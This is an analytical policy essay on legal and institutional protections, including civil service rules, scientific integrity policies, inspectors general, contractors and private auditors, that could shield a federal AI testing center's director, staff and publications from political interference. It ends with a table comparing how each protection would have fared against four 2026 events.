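Civil service rules protect employees even less against reassignment. Managers may generally give employees new duties or temporarily assign them to another office without proving misconduct. Career senior executives have some protection from forced moves in the first 120 days after a new agency head arrives, but Lutnick had been Secretary for well over a year when the plan to move the center's officials became public.

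### Schedule Policy/Career

The Trump administration has removed protections from some career jobs by reclassifying them. The new category, Schedule Policy/Career, covers positions that the president considers influential in making policy. People in these jobs keep their career status, but an agency can fire them without the usual procedures, and they cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump created a similar category, Schedule F, in October 2020, but President Biden revoked it.

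Trump put the first group of jobs into Schedule Policy/Career on June 3, 2026. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) justified the order with survey evidence that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove a seriously poor performer. If those figures are right, the old rules can protect incompetent staff as well as honest scientists. An AI testing center with a few dozen employees could suffer badly from one weak manager it could not remove.

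The order covered more than 4,800 positions and about 8,000 employees, far fewer than the 50,000 employees the administration first estimated. About 97 percent were at or above the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, suggested that the administration had chosen mostly supervisors to improve its chances in court and would probably add more jobs later. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* reported that an official had told MeriTalk there were no plans to add more job titles.

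The order reached NIST, where AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) lists senior policy advisers among the affected staff but does not mention AI evaluators. The center's testers may have kept their protections while the people who brief the Secretary on the testers' findings lost them. Evaluators at other agencies have less reason to feel safe, because Bednar found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had moved epidemiologists and other health scientists into the new category, even though it was unclear what policy work they did.

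The order may affect the center more through lawyers than through scientists. The Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* counted at least 529 legal positions across the government, plus 288 in human resources and 342 in budget and finance. A department lawyer who tells a Secretary that the law requires a report's release is now easier to fire if the lawyer's job is on the list. The Partnership also says that states with similar rules show no gains in performance. This weakens the main argument for the change, though state agencies differ from federal laboratories.

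Supporters say the rule forbids political firings. McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*, quotes the federal personnel office as saying that it "explicitly prohibits political patronage, loyalty tests, or political discrimination". But the employing agencies will enforce these bans and the protections for whistleblowers, instead of the Office of Special Counsel, an outside investigator (OPM, 2026). An employee who accuses a Secretary's staff of altering a report may therefore have to rely on that Secretary's department for protection.

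Several groups have sued over the Schedule Policy/Career job category. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that it strips employees of protections that Congress gave them. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that Congress has also given presidents broad power over civil service rules, so the outcome is uncertain. In a related case about hiring, unions have won a preliminary ruling against the personnel office, which had asked job applicants to name a Trump executive order and explain how they would advance it. According to the union AFGE, a judge blocked the question nationwide in September 2026 because it probably violated the First Amendment.

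### Scientific integrity policies and "Gold Standard Science"

Scientific integrity policies set rules for how agencies treat research and the people who do it. Typically, an employee who thinks someone has suppressed or distorted a finding can complain to a designated official, who investigates and reports to the agency's leaders. Congress gave these policies some support in the America COMPETES Act of 2007, which required the White House science office to write principles against suppressing federal scientists' findings. But the law gives a scientist no clear way to enforce those principles in court, and later bills to strengthen them have failed.

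The policies are weakest against the most senior officials. After the 2019 hurricane statement, investigators found that two leaders of the weather agency had broken its policy, but neither received a penalty. An agency's policy does not bind White House staff, and presidents can rewrite the government-wide rules.

On May 23, 2025, Trump issued an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It required agencies to return to their scientific integrity policies of January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, until they had written new ones. It also required them to undo changes they had made under Biden's scientific integrity memorandum. The definition of political interference in the 2022 and 2023 White House documents is still useful for analysis, but agencies no longer have to follow it.

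The order lists nine qualities of good science, including reproducibility, transparency, communication of uncertainty and unbiased peer review. Supporters see it as an answer to real problems, because researchers in several fields have failed to reproduce many published results. The order also cites government failures, including the CDC's use of suggestions from a teachers' union in its 2021 guidance on reopening schools. It tells agencies to protect employees from attempts to keep alternative scientific opinions from being considered. An evaluator who disagreed with a reassuring report could cite that rule.

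Critics object more to who enforces the nine qualities than to the qualities themselves. Each agency must give the job to a "senior appointee", who can be a political appointee. That person can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline. In an open letter organized by Stand Up for Science, thousands of scientists warned that appointees could use the order to punish researchers whose findings they disliked.

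That might happen with AI testing, because the center keeps some of its tests private and outsiders cannot reproduce those results. An appointee could reject an unwelcome report as neither reproducible nor transparent, but accept a welcome one that used the same private test. The critics have identified a real weakness, though there is no public evidence that anyone has used the order this way at the center.

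### Release rules for federal statistics

The government protects its official statistics partly by setting release dates before anyone knows the results. Under a 1985 directive from the White House budget office, agencies announce the release dates of major economic figures well in advance. A few officials, including the president, can see the numbers shortly before the public does, but other executive branch officials must wait until after the release to comment. A second directive, from 2008, makes statistical agencies responsible for their own press releases. Department officials may check a draft for policy statements but may not use the review to change the statistics.

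A 2018 law requires federal statistical agencies to produce objective statistics and the rest of the government to support them. A regulation adopted in October 2024 added detail, including that the agencies control what they publish and when. Together, these rules make interference easy to notice. For example, thousands of people would know at once if the monthly jobs report did not appear at 8:30 on the scheduled morning.

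The release rules still depend on officials obeying them. In June 2018 Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to the employment figures about an hour before their release, which traders took as a hint of good news, and he faced no penalty. The rules also did not prevent the dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025. An agency can also stop producing figures, as the Agriculture Department did in September 2025 when it ended its yearly report on hunger in American households, calling it redundant and politicized.

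The AI center cannot simply join this system. The law defines a statistical purpose as describing groups without identifying the people or organizations in them, whereas the center evaluates named products from named companies. But Congress could borrow the method by requiring the center to publish a summary of each evaluation 30 days after the model's launch, without political clearance, and allowing officials to remove passages for listed security reasons.

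The rule would need to cover every model the center tests, or officials could avoid publishing an awkward result by leaving that evaluation off the schedule. The center would also have to announce each test when it began, so that outsiders could notice a missing report. Companies might object that the announcement revealed an unreleased product, but the center could delay the announcement until launch. Such a rule also has a legal advantage after *Slaughter*, because it governs what officials do without limiting the president's power to fire them.

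### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct inside a department and reports to both its head and Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general can read the center's drafts and emails and interview its staff, and so can gather more evidence than any evaluator could safely give a journalist.

But an inspector general cannot order a Secretary to publish a report or reinstate a director, and investigations are slow. The findings on the hurricane statement came out about ten months after the event. In that time, an AI company might replace a disputed model twice. The Commerce inspector general also has limited ability to investigate the White House, which may now hold much of the control over the center.

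A president can also remove inspectors general, but the law requires giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons first. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them by email without doing either. That September a federal judge ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could give the required notice and fire them again. The notice rule can therefore delay a removal and make it public, but cannot prevent it.

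### A contractor-run research center

Congress or Commerce could also move the testing to a federally funded research and development center, as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed. A contractor runs such a center, so a Secretary could not fire its staff directly. Government rules let these centers see sensitive official and commercial information, and require them to work objectively and avoid conflicts of interest. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, which MITRE runs.

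Another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing program or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Contractors run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories. Several of those laboratories have long experience with classified weapons research, so their testers could compare a model's answers with classified information that a private auditor would never see.

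The objection is that the sponsoring agency still controls much of the work, because it chooses the tasks, provides the money and can require approval before publication. In 2019 the Defense Department decided not to renew the contract through which MITRE managed JASON, a group of scientists who had advised the government since about 1960. The National Nuclear Security Administration stepped in to save the group. A contractor with many other government contracts might also avoid a dispute over one AI report. The public could also learn less, because the Freedom of Information Act generally does not cover records that only the contractor holds.

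### Licensed private auditors

Private auditors could keep testing even if the government's center closed. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not become law, would have had the state approve private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have the federal government license such auditors.

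That bill tries to keep the auditors independent by requiring them to report their sources of money and check their own staff for conflicts of interest. They would lose their licenses if they misled the government about their methods or became too close to the industry. The U.S. House bill also requires large developers to hire an outside firm each year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. Neither the developer nor the firm may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer chooses the firm and may pay it.

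An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why that arrangement is risky. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports that the assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and that the factories then polluted less.

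The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying. A second inspector could also easily repeat its measurements, which is harder with AI tests. Still, it is good evidence that auditors may report the results a company wants when it chooses and pays them. The FRONTIER Act could reduce that danger by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund.

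Private auditors could also face political pressure. The Under Secretary who licensed them could revoke a license if new technology had made the auditor's methods obsolete. This rule is sensible, but a hostile official could use it against an inconvenient auditor. Expert panels could advise on these decisions but not make them. Most private auditors would also lack access to classified information about attacks foreign governments are planning.

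### Several testers in parallel

It might be safer to have several testers that answer to different people, as already happens to some extent. The NSA is helping to develop classified cyber tests, the British institute publishes results on many American models, and the nonprofit METR tests some models by agreement with their developers. Uren proposes that intelligence agencies help with testing without controlling it, which would formalize part of this division.

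Suppose each of three testers has a 30 percent chance of being unable to report a danger. If those chances are independent, the chance that none of them can report it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. But if all three are federal agencies and one instruction from the White House could silence them together, the chance could be as high as 30 percent. Adding another tester inside the executive branch therefore helps much less than adding one outside it.

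Parallel testing costs more and gives more people access to powerful unreleased models, any of whom might leak or steal something. Developers could choose the most lenient tester, or cite disagreements between testers as a reason to ignore them all. The British institute depends on its ministers, who might not want a public argument with Washington over an American company. Unless a law requires access, a developer can refuse any outside tester whose findings it dislikes.

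### The protections against four events of 2026

The table treats each protection as if it alone had applied to the center from the start of the year. The director is Collin Burns, whom the White House reportedly removed in April. The other events are the June pause in public reports, the October plan for three senior officials to report to the White House, and the name change in autumn.

A law could protect the center's legal name but might not stop officials from using a different one. In September 2025 Trump told the government to call the Defense Department the "Department of War", although only Congress can change its legal name.

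| Protection | Director removed | Staff redirected | Publication stopped | Mission renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-cause rule for the director | Prevented, if Burns had taken office, refused to resign and won in court | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Commission with quorum and voting rules | Delayed, since the president might have to replace members first | Delayed until a majority agreed | Delayed until a majority agreed | Legal name protected by the founding law |
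| Civil service rules | Delayed, but only for a career official past probation | Little effect on a temporary assignment | No effect | No effect |
| Scientific integrity policy | Exposed, if someone complained and the agency published the result | Exposed, on the same conditions | Exposed, on the same conditions | No effect |
| Release rules like those for statistics | No effect | No effect | Prevented, if a law set the date and courts enforced it; otherwise exposed | No effect |
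| Inspector general | Exposed, probably months later | Exposed, but only Commerce's part | Exposed, but only Commerce's part | No effect |
| Contractor-run research center | Delayed, because the contractor would employ the director | Delayed, because the contractor would have to agree | Delayed at most, if the agency controlled publication | No effect |
| Licensed private auditors | No effect | No effect | Partly prevented, if companies had to publish the audits | No effect |
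| Several testers in parallel | No effect | No effect | Partly exposed, by results from testers outside the government | No effect |
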